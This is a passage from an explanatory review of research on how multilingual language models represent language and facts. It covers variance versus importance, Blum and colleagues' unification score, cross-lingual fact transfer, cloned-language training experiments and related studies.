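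Real models do show such clusters. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. They averaged the representations for each language. In the first, middle and last of the model's 16 layers, 98% to 99% of sentences were closest to the average of their own language. This is limited evidence that language takes up most of the representation. Averaging so many sentences removes most of their content, so the averages differ mainly in language, and a sentence can be closest to its own language's average even if language explains only a modest share of the variance.

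### Why a large share does not show reliance

In the network with binary inputs, the hard feature explained about 5% of the variance, but the network's answers about that feature depended completely on that 5%. Lampinen and colleagues checked this by shifting the representations along the direction that separates a feature's two values. They could flip every answer about either feature without changing the answers about the other. Only an extremely large shift along the hard feature's direction also changed answers about the easy feature. Flipping the answers about the hard feature took a smaller shift than flipping those about the easy one, because the representations of its two values lie closer together.

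In a linear network, a feature's share of the hidden layer's variance can change without changing the network's outputs. If the activations along one direction triple and the weights applied to them shrink to a third, the outputs stay the same but the variance in that direction becomes nine times as large. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every way a two-layer linear network can solve a task perfectly, including one whose hidden representations form the outline of an elephant. It also proves that this freedom to vary the representations largely disappears if the network has to be robust to random noise in its weights. Training may push networks towards such robust solutions, so shares of variance aren't necessarily arbitrary in practice, but they still don't measure a feature's importance.

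Many large language models produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often regardless of what the text says. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, which they attribute to massive activations. If that component holds 97% of the variance and language explains a fifth of the rest, language explains only 0.6% of the total. Determining whether language dominates the content of the representation therefore requires removing that component first. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%.

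This also affects how to interpret an experiment in *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), which kept only the eight highest-variance directions out of 768 in several layers of GPT-2, an older language model. Those directions held about 95% of the variance, but perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) rose from 47 to 3,441, so the discarded 5% clearly mattered. But Delisle and Tan found 97% of GPT-2's variance on one component, so the directions Salfati kept may have contained little content of any kind, easy or hard.

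Low-variance directions can also contain clear information. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a direction that separates true from false statements accounted for 7.5% of the variance on average across nine tasks, compared with 26.9% for the highest-variance direction perpendicular to it. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a linear probe could distinguish information a model learned in one round of fine-tuning from information it learned in another, although the two groups overlapped completely in a plot of the top two components.

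Language models can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require, according to earlier work cited in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), just as image classifiers can compute a core feature without using it. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) finds that models represent different languages along largely separate directions. Pushing a model's representations along these directions systematically changed its scores for the next token, but gave only limited control over the text it wrote.

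Interventions like these are better evidence than variance that a model relies on a feature, but they can still miss features it uses. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually choose what to intervene on by first looking for strong signals, so they tend to test the easy features. A strong intervention can also hide the effect of another feature that normally contributes to the answer.

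A dominant feature can influence what a model learns later. Lampinen and colleagues used the representations of their finished networks to train new classifiers on a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were strongly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. The representation is these classifiers' input, so a feature that accounts for more of its variation has an advantage, much as a larger object does in an image.

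In the small models Blum and colleagues studied, the more similarly a model represented the same fact in its two languages, the better it recalled facts in the language it had not learned them in, with a correlation of 0.97. Greater separation by language therefore went with worse recall across languages, but the correlation alone doesn't establish that the separation causes the failure, because both also depend on how much parallel data the model has seen.

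## Input language as the easy feature: facts that do not cross between languages

When a commercial language model answers a question correctly in Greek but not in English, outsiders usually can't tell whether its training text also contained the fact in English. Blum and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers on artificial text, so they knew which facts appeared in which language. In their explanation, facts fail to transfer because the input's language is easy to extract and often gives a hint about the answer. The easier it is to extract and the more it reveals about the answer, the more strongly a model separates its representations by language.

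### Two artificial languages

The data contain four types of fact about each invented person: city of birth, year of birth, city of death and year of death. The cities are random, and the year of death is the year of birth plus a random lifespan.

Each artificial language is a set of templates, which are strings of random words with one slot for a name and a final slot for the answer. One template for deaths in the first language is "house Frank ist [name] passed for What W [answer]". The words mean nothing, but a model can learn which type of answer follows them. The second language's templates use different words, but names, cities and years look the same in both.

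Between 0% and 30% of the births and deaths appear in both languages (the parallel data), and the rest appear in only one. The researchers split the data by event, not by person, so a name can appear in both languages even when one contains only the person's birth and the other only the death.

The researchers left some combinations of fact and template out of the training data and used them for two tests. The first test presents a fact in the same language as in training, but with a template the model has not seen paired with that fact. The second uses templates from the other language. The model has seen these templates with other names, but has never seen the fact in that language.

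Models with about 2 million parameters scored above 99% on the first test. On the second, they scored between 40% and 100%, and more parallel data led to higher scores.

Some facts crossed between languages even without parallel data. Blum and colleagues remark that such a model has no formal basis for matching templates across the two languages, but the data may contain clues. Deaths happen later than births, so a model could use the years to identify which templates in each language are about deaths. Templates about the same event also tend to share words, so a model that had matched the templates for years could then match those for cities.

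### The language feature grows, then shrinks

Early in training, a model can't yet recall facts about individual people, but it can lower its loss by learning which cities and years are common in each language.

The model then begins to use names, at first imprecisely. In a run without parallel data, using a model from the Pythia family, Blum and colleagues counted the errors in which the model gave the answer for someone else with the same first or last name. The share of all errors that were of this kind rose for a while and then fell. To recall a fact reliably, a model has to combine the whole name with the type of fact.

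The language feature follows a similar course. When language was highly informative, the share of variance it explained grew quickly early in training relative to the share explained by the fact's identity. It later shrank, but still ended up larger than in models where language was uninformative. Riemenschneider and Frank's *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* describes a comparable course in three real multilingual models, whose representations were language-specific at first and gradually converged during pretraining.

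Blum and colleagues also displayed the similarities between representations as a grid. They put sentences with the same answer next to each other and sorted them by language within each answer. The four sentences about Athens and Patras, in the earlier example where language explains 90% of the variance, give these cosine similarities:

| | Athens, Greek | Athens, English | Patras, Greek | Patras, English |
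|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens, Greek | 1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Athens, English | −0.8 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Patras, Greek | 0.8 | −1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Patras, English | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1 |

High and low values alternate in a checkerboard pattern because language affects the representations more than the city does. If the city mattered more, the high values would form two solid blocks along the diagonal.

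The checkerboard pattern appeared early in training. In models that transferred facts poorly, it was still there at the end, most clearly in the lowest layers. With 8% parallel data, for example, language was the main influence on similarity in the first two layers of the finished model, while the pattern was much weaker with 30%.

### A score for unified representations

To compare many models, Blum and colleagues reduced these similarities to a single number, the unification score:

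$$U = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\frac{\text{sim}(X_f, Y_f)}{\text{sim}(X_f, X_f)}\right]$$

Here $X_f$ is the set of sentences that state fact $f$ in one language, $Y_f$ is the set that states it in the other, and sim is the average cosine similarity between the sentences of two sets. A score of 1 means that a model's representations of a fact are as similar across the two languages as across different wordings in one language. The paper's prose describes the denominator as the similarity between different facts in the same language, but its formula and pseudocode compare sentences that state the same fact.

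In the example of Athens and Patras, the two sentences about Athens have a similarity of −0.8. If all Greek wordings of the fact have the same representation, the denominator is 1, so the score is also −0.8. If the language coordinate shrank from ±3 to ±0.3, the score would rise to 0.83, although a probe could still detect the language perfectly.

Blum and colleagues calculated the score once from the model's activations and once from gradients, which are the changes that training on a sentence would make to the model's parameters. Across training runs, the correlation with recall in the other language was 0.97 for the activation score and 0.94 for the gradient score.

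These high correlations depend on the choice of measure. The researchers also trained a linear probe to identify the language from the representation of a fact in the parallel data, expecting it to fail if the representations were unified. The probe's accuracy predicted transfer much less well, which is unsurprising because a probe can find a feature that explains very little of the variance.

The unification score does not compare different facts, so a model that gave every sentence the same representation would score 1 even if it could not recall any facts. Blum and colleagues also used a second version, which multiplies the score by recall in the original language and so prevents such a model from scoring well.

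They then tested whether the score could replace a test of recall across languages. They trained 110 models, with parallel data ranging from 0% to 20% and the remaining facts split between the languages in ratios from 1:1 to 20:1. They repeatedly drew a random third of these models and selected one by various criteria. Selecting by recall in the original language worked very badly, unsurprisingly, since almost all the models were nearly perfect at it. Selecting by the unification score worked about as well as using a small test set of questions in the other language.

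The score can also help developers decide when to stop training. The researchers compared it with the simple rule of choosing the last checkpoint (saved copy of the model) among those with the best recall in the original language. The two methods usually selected checkpoints of similar quality, but using the score avoided some cases in which the model had begun to overfit. The score is practical because computing it requires only parallel sentences from the training data, whereas testing transfer requires facts that the developers know to be absent from one of the languages.

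### Why the query misses the fact

In a single layer of weights, a training step on one sentence changes the output for another in proportion to the dot product of their representations. Separated representations can therefore block recall. For example, if the training data state in Greek but not in English that a woman called Maria was born in Athens, a model that represents the two languages separately may fail to recall this in English.

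1. The Greek sentence produces the representation $h_G$, and training raises the score of Athens for inputs whose representation resembles it.
2. Later, someone asks the question in English, which produces the representation $h_E$. If the model represents the two languages alike, $h_G \cdot h_E$ is large and Athens gets nearly the full increase. If the two representations are perpendicular, the product is zero and Athens gets nothing.
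3. The English answer then depends on other things the model has learned, such as which cities are common in English text or which city goes with a similar name.

Training does not correct this error, because the model already predicts the Greek sentence well and the data contain no English sentence about Maria's birth that would produce a loss.

The gradient version of the unification score measures the same effect for the whole network. If $g_G$ and $g_E$ are the gradients of the loss on the Greek and English sentences, a small training step on the Greek sentence changes the loss on the English sentence by about $-\eta\, g_G \cdot g_E$, where $\eta$ is the step size. When the gradients point in similar directions, a network that learns the fact in Greek also learns it in English.

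Facts do not transfer between the languages even though a name such as "Maria" is the same token in both. Each name goes with up to four answers, so a model has to combine the name with the type of fact, and the words that indicate the type differ between the languages. A model that has learned an answer for "Maria" combined with the Greek words for a birthplace may have learned nothing about "Maria" combined with the English ones.

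This also suggests why parallel data help with people who do not appear in them. For a person whose birth appears in both languages, the Greek and English words for a birthplace lead to the same city. A model that represents both sets of words alike has to learn that city only once, and can then use the shared representation for everyone else, including Maria.

Larger models may fail for a similar reason. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) studied multiple-choice reasoning questions in several languages and attributed inconsistent answers to the models' reliance on separate subspaces for individual languages.

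### Making language more or less informative

Parallel data affect both unification and transfer, so Blum and colleagues kept them constant while they varied the informativeness of language.

Informativeness here is the mutual information between the language $L$ and the answer $C$, which is how many bits knowing one saves, on average, in describing the other:

$$I(C;L) = \sum_{c,\ell} p(c,\ell)\,\log_2\frac{p(c,\ell)}{p(c)\,p(\ell)}$$

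Suppose there are only two cities and two equally common languages. In one language, 80% of the births are in the first city and 20% in the second, and in the other language it is the reverse. Then

$$I = 0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

An even split gives zero bits, a 60/40 split gives only 0.03, and a 95/5 split gives 0.71. Some informativeness arises by chance even in random data. If 40 people born in a city are each assigned to one of the two languages at random, a split of 23 to 17 is quite ordinary.

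The researchers started from a dataset that was divided equally between the languages and had little or no parallel data, and made two larger versions of it. Suppose a city has 30 births in the first language and 20 in the second. The balanced version adds ten new births in that city to the second language, so each language has 30. The imbalanced version adds the same ten births to the first language, so the split becomes 40 to 20. Both versions contain the same events, the same number of examples and the same parallel data.

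Models trained on the imbalanced version transferred facts worse, and their representations showed a stronger checkerboard. This is better evidence than the correlation between unification and transfer, because the two versions differed only in the relation between language and answer.

This doesn't prove that separation was the whole cause, however. In the imbalanced data, a typical fact appears in the language where its city is common, so that city is an unlikely answer when the question is in the other language. Guessing from the language could therefore reduce recall even if the representations were fairly well unified.

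### Making language harder to detect

Blum and colleagues then varied how easy it was to detect the language, by changing the way they split text into tokens:

| Setting | Tokens | What reveals the language |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Whole words | Any single word of the template |
| Cased | Single characters | Any letter, because one language is in lower case and the other in capitals |
| All lower case | Single characters | Only combinations of letters |

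Names and answers kept their usual spelling in all three settings. For the same share of parallel data, the models with all templates in lower case had the best recall across languages, and language explained less of the variance in their representations.

The most useful comparison is between the two character settings, which have the same tokenizer and essentially the same text. The word setting also differs from them in other ways, such as the number of tokens in a sentence. Because the template words are random, the letters that two lower-case templates share are unrelated to their meaning, so shared letters can make the languages harder to tell apart but can't help a model translate.

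In *An In-Vitro Study on Cross-Lingual Generalization in Language Models*, Cosma (2026) generated two artificial languages with the same grammar and concepts but different word forms, and varied how similar those forms were. Cosma withheld a quarter of the words for properties from the smaller language and tested whether a model could produce them there. Across 700 runs, models usually did better with a small vocabulary of word pieces (tokens) than with a large one, because large vocabularies turned more words into single tokens that belonged to only one language. Models also did better when the withheld words shared more tokens with words in the training data, with a correlation of 0.62.

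This agrees with Blum and colleagues' findings about tokenizers, though probably for a different reason. In Cosma's test, a model had to produce word forms it had never seen, so it needed pieces to build them from. In Blum and colleagues' experiments, the answers were city names and years that looked the same in both languages. Cosma also found that raw similarity between the languages mattered less than vocabulary size and the amount of text in the smaller language.

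Adding more templates also substantially improved recall across languages, even though it made the test harder. In this experiment, no single token revealed the language, so a model could detect it only by learning which templates belonged together. With more templates, that grouping takes more learning, so the language feature has a longer description length. But each fact also appears in more wordings, which could help a model store the fact in a form that depends less on any particular wording, whether or not the model can detect the language.

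Ten times as many events, ten times as much training and a change in model size all failed to help. The compression theory can explain why more events did not help, but if the cause were how well language predicts the answer, they should have helped somewhat. With the number of cities fixed, a larger number of random events is divided more evenly between the languages, so language should predict the answer less well.

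### The same failure in a simple regression

Blum and colleagues reproduced the failure in a regression model that had no hidden layers. Its inputs were the language and a separate indicator for each person. The indicators alone were enough to give every answer correctly, and the model was always 100% accurate in the language of training:

| Share of variance in the answers explained by language | Accuracy in the other language |
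|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 77.9% |
| 10% | 73.3% |

A simplified version with two cities makes it possible to work out why. Let $y_i = +1$ or $-1$ be the city of person $i$, and $\ell_i = +1$ or $-1$ the language in which that person appears. The model's output is

$$f_i = s\,\ell_i\,v + w_i$$

where $s$ is the size of the language feature, $v$ is its weight and $w_i$ is the weight for the person. Any value of $v$ allows a perfect fit, as long as each person's weight makes up the difference. If training starts from zero and minimises squared error, it ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. In that solution, language contributes

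$$b = s\,v = r\,\frac{n s^2}{1+n s^2}$$

to the output, where $n$ is the number of people and $r$ is the average of $\ell_i y_i$. For an 80/20 split, $r$ is 0.6. When the question comes in the other language, this contribution changes sign, so the output becomes $y_i - 2b\,\ell_i$ instead of $y_i$. The table gives the results for 1,000 people:

| Size of the language feature, $s$ | Contribution of language, $b$ | Output in the other language for a typical person with $y_i = \ell_i = 1$ | Accuracy in the other language |
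|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | −0.09 | 20% |
| 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 100% |

In the first row, the weight for a typical person is only 0.4, because language supplies the other 0.6 of the answer. When language changes sign, 0.4 is too small to outweigh it. The model still gets the 20% who are exceptions right, because their weights had to become large enough during training to overcome the contribution of language.

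Making the language feature smaller solves the problem, as Blum and colleagues found when they rescaled the inputs in their own regression. More data can make the problem worse, because the language feature occurs in every example, while each indicator occurs only in the examples about one person. The contribution of language therefore grows with the number of people. If $s = 0.03$ and the split between the languages stays at 80/20, going from 1,000 to 10,000 people raises $b$ to 0.54 and lowers accuracy in the other language from 100% to 20%. Longer training has no effect once the fit is perfect.

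The regression mixes the two kinds of failure that shortcut features can cause. It uses the same weight for a person in both languages, so it doesn't store facts separately for each language, but it makes errors because it uses language for part of the answer. A transformer can make this mistake and can also separate its representations by language, so the regression explains only part of what happens in the larger models.

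### Does unification guarantee transfer?

Blum and colleagues conclude that facts transfer only when a model's representations are unified. The correlation of 0.97 also suggests the reverse, that facts transfer whenever the representations are unified.

Both claims hold approximately in the artificial languages. Unification is a matter of degree, since models with poorly unified representations still recalled some facts in the other language. The researchers intervened on the training data and the tokenizer, not on the representations themselves. Their results therefore show that a more prominent language feature worsens transfer, but not how much of the effect is due to the separation that the score measures.

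Evidence from larger models casts some doubt on the claim that unification is sufficient. In *Alignment without Transfer*, Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 1-billion-parameter models, either on one language or on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. They compared four tokenizers with vocabularies of equal size, covering 2, 5, 20 or 419 languages, so tokenizers that covered fewer languages had more tokens for each.

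Models whose tokenizers covered fewer languages generally represented translated sentences more similarly in the first half of the network. They also shared more of their factual knowledge between languages. To measure this sharing, the researchers switched off the 100 neurons that mattered most for a fact in one language and compared the damage in another language with the damage from switching off that language's own top 100. After a correction for neurons that matter for recalling facts in general, the ratio for French was 0.34 with the 419-language tokenizer and 0.56 with the 2-language one. For Arabic, the ratios were 0.10 and 0.33. Chinese showed little systematic change.

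Yet the benefit of training on two languages was almost the same for every tokenizer. Von Rad and colleagues measured this benefit as how much a model's loss on one language fell when its training data also included the other. Averaged over the language pairs, the benefit with each tokenizer was within half a percentage point of the overall mean.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The loss on ordinary text depends on much more than facts, so a model could recall many more facts across languages without noticeably changing it. The test of shared neurons covered only facts that the model already recalled correctly in both languages, and the model may have learned those facts separately in each.

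The measure of similarity is also more lenient than the unification score. It counts how often a sentence and its translation are closer to each other than either is to any other sentence in the opposite language. The four sentences about Athens and Patras would get a perfect result because the Greek sentence about Athens has a similarity of −0.8 to its translation and −1 to the English sentence about Patras. Yet their unification score is −0.8, so translations can match perfectly by this measure while the two languages remain far apart.

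The German and French results are harder to reconcile with the account of Blum and colleagues. Giving a language more of the vocabulary produces longer tokens that are more likely to belong to that language alone. This should make the language easier to detect and the representations less unified, but the representations of translations became more similar. Better tokens may help a model work out the meaning of a sentence in earlier layers, and this may outweigh the effect on language detection. Von Rad and colleagues did find that the correct answers to factual questions became readable in earlier layers.

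Representations of two languages can also be arranged in the same way but lie in different parts of the space. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, distinguish similarity, where sentences have the same neighbours in both languages, from alignment, where the model encodes shared information along the same directions. They generated artificial languages that share abstract grammatical rules but differ in their words and lower-level rules. Similarity appeared in the middle layers even when they trained a separate model on each language. Alignment appeared in models trained on both languages with enough sentences that mixed the two.

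An output layer trained on one language can work for the other only if their representations are aligned, because $h_G \cdot h_E$ is zero if the languages use perpendicular directions, however similar their arrangement. Cosine similarity between translations detects this difference, which is a point in favour of the unification score. But if all representations contain the same large component, as in models with massive activations, every pair of sentences looks similar, and the score approaches 1 whether or not the model has unified its facts.

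### When names differ too

Transfer is also easier between the artificial languages than between many real ones, because names and answers consist of the same tokens in both artificial languages. With Greek and English, a model that has learned about "Αθήνα" still has to connect it with "Athens".

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested whether facts transfer from English to Persian, which share neither a script nor much vocabulary. They continued training an English-trained model on Persian text, after removing every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. They asked the model to choose the right answer from five plausible ones, such as several Iranian cities for the birthplace of an Iranian. Most of the facts the model knew in English did not transfer to Persian. Facts about Persian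 subjects, which were much rarer in the English text, hardly transferred.

Besides the spelling of names, this experiment differs from that of Blum and colleagues in that the model learned the languages one after the other and never saw a subject's name in Persian, because all mentions of the subject were removed. The result still suggests that recall in real languages may fall below the 40% seen in the least successful artificial models.

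Names also matter in models trained on many languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, asked 12 models about 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and also asked them to translate the names in those facts. When a model could translate neither the subject nor the answer between two languages, it rarely answered correctly in both. The better a model translated subjects between two languages, the more often it recalled the same facts in both, with a correlation above 0.7. Adding the subject's English name to the question improved recall considerably.

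But models that translated the names correctly did not always recall the fact in both languages, so Liu and colleagues conclude that matching names may be necessary for consistent recall but is not sufficient. This fits the explanation that a model needs more than a shared "Maria" to recall in English a birthplace it learned in Greek, because it also has to represent the type of fact alike in both languages.

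Each fact in the artificial languages takes a single step from a name to an answer. A question such as "In which country was Maria born?" may need two steps, from Maria to Athens and from Athens to Greece, and a model could have unified representations for one step but not the other. The experiments also involved only two languages, each with the same four types of fact. With more languages, a model could unify some of them and keep others apart, and a fact could cross between two languages through a third.

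## Identical languages written with different tokens

Greek and English differ in script, grammar, subject matter and much else, so a model's failure to share facts between them could have many causes. To rule out most of these, researchers train models on cloned languages, two copies of one language that differ only in their tokens. If the tokenizer has $V$ tokens, numbered from 0 to $V-1$, the first clone uses the ordinary numbers and the second adds $V$ to each of them. With a vocabulary of 16,000, "dog" might be token 812 in one clone and 16,812 in the other. The two tokens start with unrelated random embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network), so the model has to learn from the text that they mean the same thing.

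Any single token identifies which clone a text is in, so the language is as easy to extract as possible. The language is unrelated to the content, because the researchers assign passages to the clones at random. Names also have different tokens in the two clones, whereas Blum and colleagues spelled names, cities and years the same way in both of their artificial languages.

### Equal and unequal amounts of text

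A model might be expected to treat two clones as one language. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, tested this with transformers of 85 million parameters, trained on English books. The table gives perplexity on new text, where lower is better:

| Training text | First clone | Second clone |
|---|---|---|
| One language, 1.2 billion tokens | 21.9 | |
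| One language, half as much | 25.3 | |
| One language, a tenth as much | 48.4 | |
| Two clones, split 50/50 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Two clones, split 90/10 | 22.5 | 32.8 |

With a 50/50 split, the model did slightly worse on each clone than a model trained only on that clone's half of the text. The other half therefore didn't help, even though it was in the same language with different token numbers.

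With a 90/10 split, the rarer clone benefited a great deal. Its perplexity was 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on the same amount of text in one language. A single-language model would have needed about twice as much text to match it. The gradients for the same passage written in each clone were also more similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.53 after the 90/10 split and 0.07 after the 50/50 split, so a training step on one clone was much more likely to help with the other. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on language-understanding tasks in the first clone, those trained on more unequal splits did better at the same tasks in the second.

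This advantage grew with longer training and was larger in a bigger model. After 4.8 billion tokens, the model with the 90/10 split was better on both clones than the one with the 50/50 split, even though it had been trained on far less of the second clone.

Schäfer and colleagues also got some of the benefit with equal total amounts of data from each clone. They used a 90/10 split for the first half of training and a 10/90 split for the second. With 3.6 billion tokens, this gave perplexities of 21.5 and 19.3, compared with 22.2 for both clones under a constant 50/50 split. Training on only the first clone and then only the second worked badly, because the model forgot the first almost completely.

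These results don't settle why a dominant language helps. One plausible reason is that the rarer clone has too little text for the model to learn English again from scratch, while connecting its tokens to what the model already knows takes less text. With equal amounts of text, the model learns both clones at the same pace, and neither gets far enough ahead for the model to benefit from connecting the other to it.

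This result concerns a different kind of imbalance from the one that Blum and colleagues found makes transfer worse. Schäfer and colleagues varied how much text there was in each language and left the content to chance, so which clone a text was written in didn't help predict its topic. Blum and colleagues kept the amounts equal and varied which facts each language mentioned, so the language helped the model guess a city. Real training data usually contain both kinds of imbalance. For example, there is less Greek text than English, and a larger share of it is about Greek cities.

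The benefit of unequal amounts was much weaker for English and French. With separate vocabularies, a model trained on 10% French reached a perplexity of 31.9 in French, compared with 34.1 for a model trained on that French text alone. The gradients for translated sentences were no more similar than with a 50/50 split. Even when the two languages shared their common word pieces, the advantage disappeared with longer training, and none of the changing schedules improved results in both languages.

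### More than two copies

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained models on up to eight clones, with equal amounts of text in each. In one comparison, a model with 42 million parameters needed 5.0 times as many steps to reach a given loss with eight clones as with one. If it had learned each clone separately, it would have needed about eight times as many. Each clone therefore needed roughly five eighths of the text that a single language would have required, so learning one clone helped only a little with the others. Schäfer and colleagues found a similar benefit with ten equal clones, each of which did as well as a single language with 1.7 times as much text.

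The losses also levelled off at a higher value when there were more clones, which suggests that the models were using part of their capacity to learn the same things repeatedly. To check this, Howe and Wingate replaced the second of two clones with either Russian text or random tokens. The Russian text also held back the model's progress in English, but the random tokens did not. The model therefore did worse because it had a second language to learn, not merely because it saw half as much English per step.

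A network of the same design can represent the clones without this loss of efficiency, but ordinary training from random embeddings doesn't find that solution. When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens identical embeddings at the start and then let them change freely, the model learned as efficiently as with one language. They also took a model trained on one language, duplicated its embeddings and continued training on several clones. It returned to its original performance within 2% of the original number of steps.

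Parallel data helped less than the experiments of Blum and colleagues suggest. Howe and Wingate added passages that appeared first in one clone and then in another. Their small models soon translated these almost perfectly, but with up to six clones their loss on ordinary text hardly improved. With eight clones and enough translations, it improved suddenly. The largest model, with about a billion parameters, showed the same sudden improvement with eight clones, but only once translations made up half the training data. With weight decay, six clones were enough when three quarters of the data were translations.

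Howe and Wingate also tried a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for representing a passage more like its copy in another clone than like other passages. With two clones it had no measurable benefit. With four it closed about 26% of the gap to a single language, and with six or eight it closed more than 80%. They can't explain why the methods work better with more clones. Limited capacity may be part of the reason, since storing eight copies wastes more of it than storing two.

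### A board game in several languages

The clone experiments mostly measure loss on ordinary text. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) used a setting where they could check whether a model represents a situation the same way internally in both languages. In Othello, two players place black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares. A model reads the moves of a game and predicts a legal next move. Each "language" has its own tokens for the moves, but the games and the rules are the same.

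The researchers trained a probe to read the state of the board from the model's sixth layer while the model processed games in one language, then tested the probe on games in the other. If the model represented the board the same way in both languages, the probe should still work. It got about 97% of the squares right in the language it was trained on but 53% in the other, so the representations were largely separate.

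They next made a few moves use the same token in both languages. They call these anchor tokens:

| Shared moves | Both languages use one token per move | Second language uses one to three tokens per move | Second language writes row and column separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 47% | 51% |
| 1 | 82% | 47% | 59% |
| 2 | 97% | 73% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Four shared moves were enough to align the representations in all three cases. Anchors could also align languages indirectly. When one language shared tokens with a second, and the second shared different tokens with a third, the first and third became more aligned even though they had no tokens in common.

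Hua and colleagues then tested whether aligned models transfer what they learn in one language to the other. They trained new models only on games that began with the same three moves, which left the models room to improve, and fine-tuned them on unrestricted games in one language. The models got better at predicting legal moves in that language but worse in the other, even when they had eight anchor tokens and well-aligned representations.

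The problem was solved by having the model read either language but always predict the next move in a third, common set of tokens. Fine-tuning on one input language then improved the other too. The second language improved about as much as the first when both used one token per move, and somewhat less when the languages were more complicated.

A likely explanation is that in the ordinary models each language has its own output weights. Fine-tuning on one language teaches the model to raise the scores of that language's tokens and lower those of all others, so it can worsen predictions in the other language even while the model's representation of the board improves. If so, a model needs both aligned representations and a way to turn them into answers in either language. But the test fine-tuned a finished model, whereas the models of Blum and colleagues learned their facts while still learning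 both languages. Their answers also used the same tokens in each language.

### What one exposure is worth in another language

Neither a model's loss on ordinary text nor the legality of its moves in a game measures whether it can recall a fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) combined cloned languages with invented facts, and also trained models on real languages.

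The researchers wrote 2,048 facts that no existing text could contain, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. For each fact and language, a language model generated 200 to 300 short documents that mention the fact in different ways, along with five multiple-choice questions. The researchers divided the facts into 16 groups and mixed the documents into ordinary training text. Each group appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, with one group for every combination of the two counts.

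They then fitted a linear regression to the model's accuracy on the questions in one language:

$$\text{accuracy} = c + b_{\text{same}}\,n_{\text{same}} + b_{\text{other}}\,n_{\text{other}} + \text{error}$$

Here $n_{\text{same}}$ is the number of times a fact appeared in the language of the questions, and $n_{\text{other}}$ is the number of times it appeared in the other language. The coefficients $b_{\text{same}}$ and $b_{\text{other}}$ are the gains in accuracy from one such exposure, and $c$ is the accuracy that the line predicts without any. The cross-lingual equivalence score is

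$$\text{CL}_{\text{eq}} = 100 \times \frac{b_{\text{other}}}{b_{\text{same}}}$$

averaged over both directions. A score of 100% means that an exposure in either language is equally useful, and 0% means that exposures in the other language are useless.

For English questions in one English–Arabic model, $b_{\text{same}}$ was 0.00049 and $b_{\text{other}}$ was 0.0000031. A thousand English exposures therefore raised accuracy by 49 percentage points, and a thousand Arabic exposures raised it by 0.3. The score for this direction is 0.3/49, or about 0.6%.

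The model, which had 360 million parameters and trained on equal amounts of English and Arabic, scored 0.9% averaged over both directions. An English–Russian model of the same size scored 1.9%, and an English–Arabic model with 7 billion parameters scored 5.9%. All three scores are close to zero given the uncertainty, which for the first model ranges from −5.5% to 7.4%. However, adding Arabic text slightly improved the smaller English–Arabic model's perplexity in English, so training on one language can improve a model's general performance in another without transferring facts.

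The percentages are less reliable than the comparisons between models. Accuracy rises steeply over the first few hundred exposures and then flattens out, so a straight line fits it poorly. Gaber and colleagues also tried a logarithmic curve, which fitted better and gave much lower scores for weak transfer, such as 0.15% instead of 0.9% for the small English–Arabic model. They prefer the linear version because the parameters of the curve are hard to tell apart. Both methods put the main results in the same order. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points mean little.

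### Separate knowledge in identical languages

Two clones of English scored −2.6%, which is indistinguishable from zero. A model with 7 billion parameters scored −1.5%. Even when both clones contained the same text apart from the invented facts, the score was −0.1%.

Gaber and colleagues found that the models had learned very similar structures for the two clones. Words whose embeddings were neighbours in one clone were usually neighbours in the other, and a single linear transformation could bring many matching tokens close together. Without it, the embeddings of matching tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.01, and the two halves of the vocabulary were no more alike than those of separately trained models. Doshi and colleagues describe this situation, in which two languages have the same arrangement but lie in different directions.

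To find out how much the clones need to have in common, the researchers made each pair of matching tokens share part of their embedding. Training then updated the shared numbers together and the rest separately:

| Share of the embedding in common | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | −2.6% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 82.7% |
| 90% | 95.8% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% |

Most of the change happened somewhere between 20% and 50%, but no values in between were tested. A second set of invented facts, about people with common names, showed the same pattern, with 4.0% at the 20% point and 57.9% at the 50% point.

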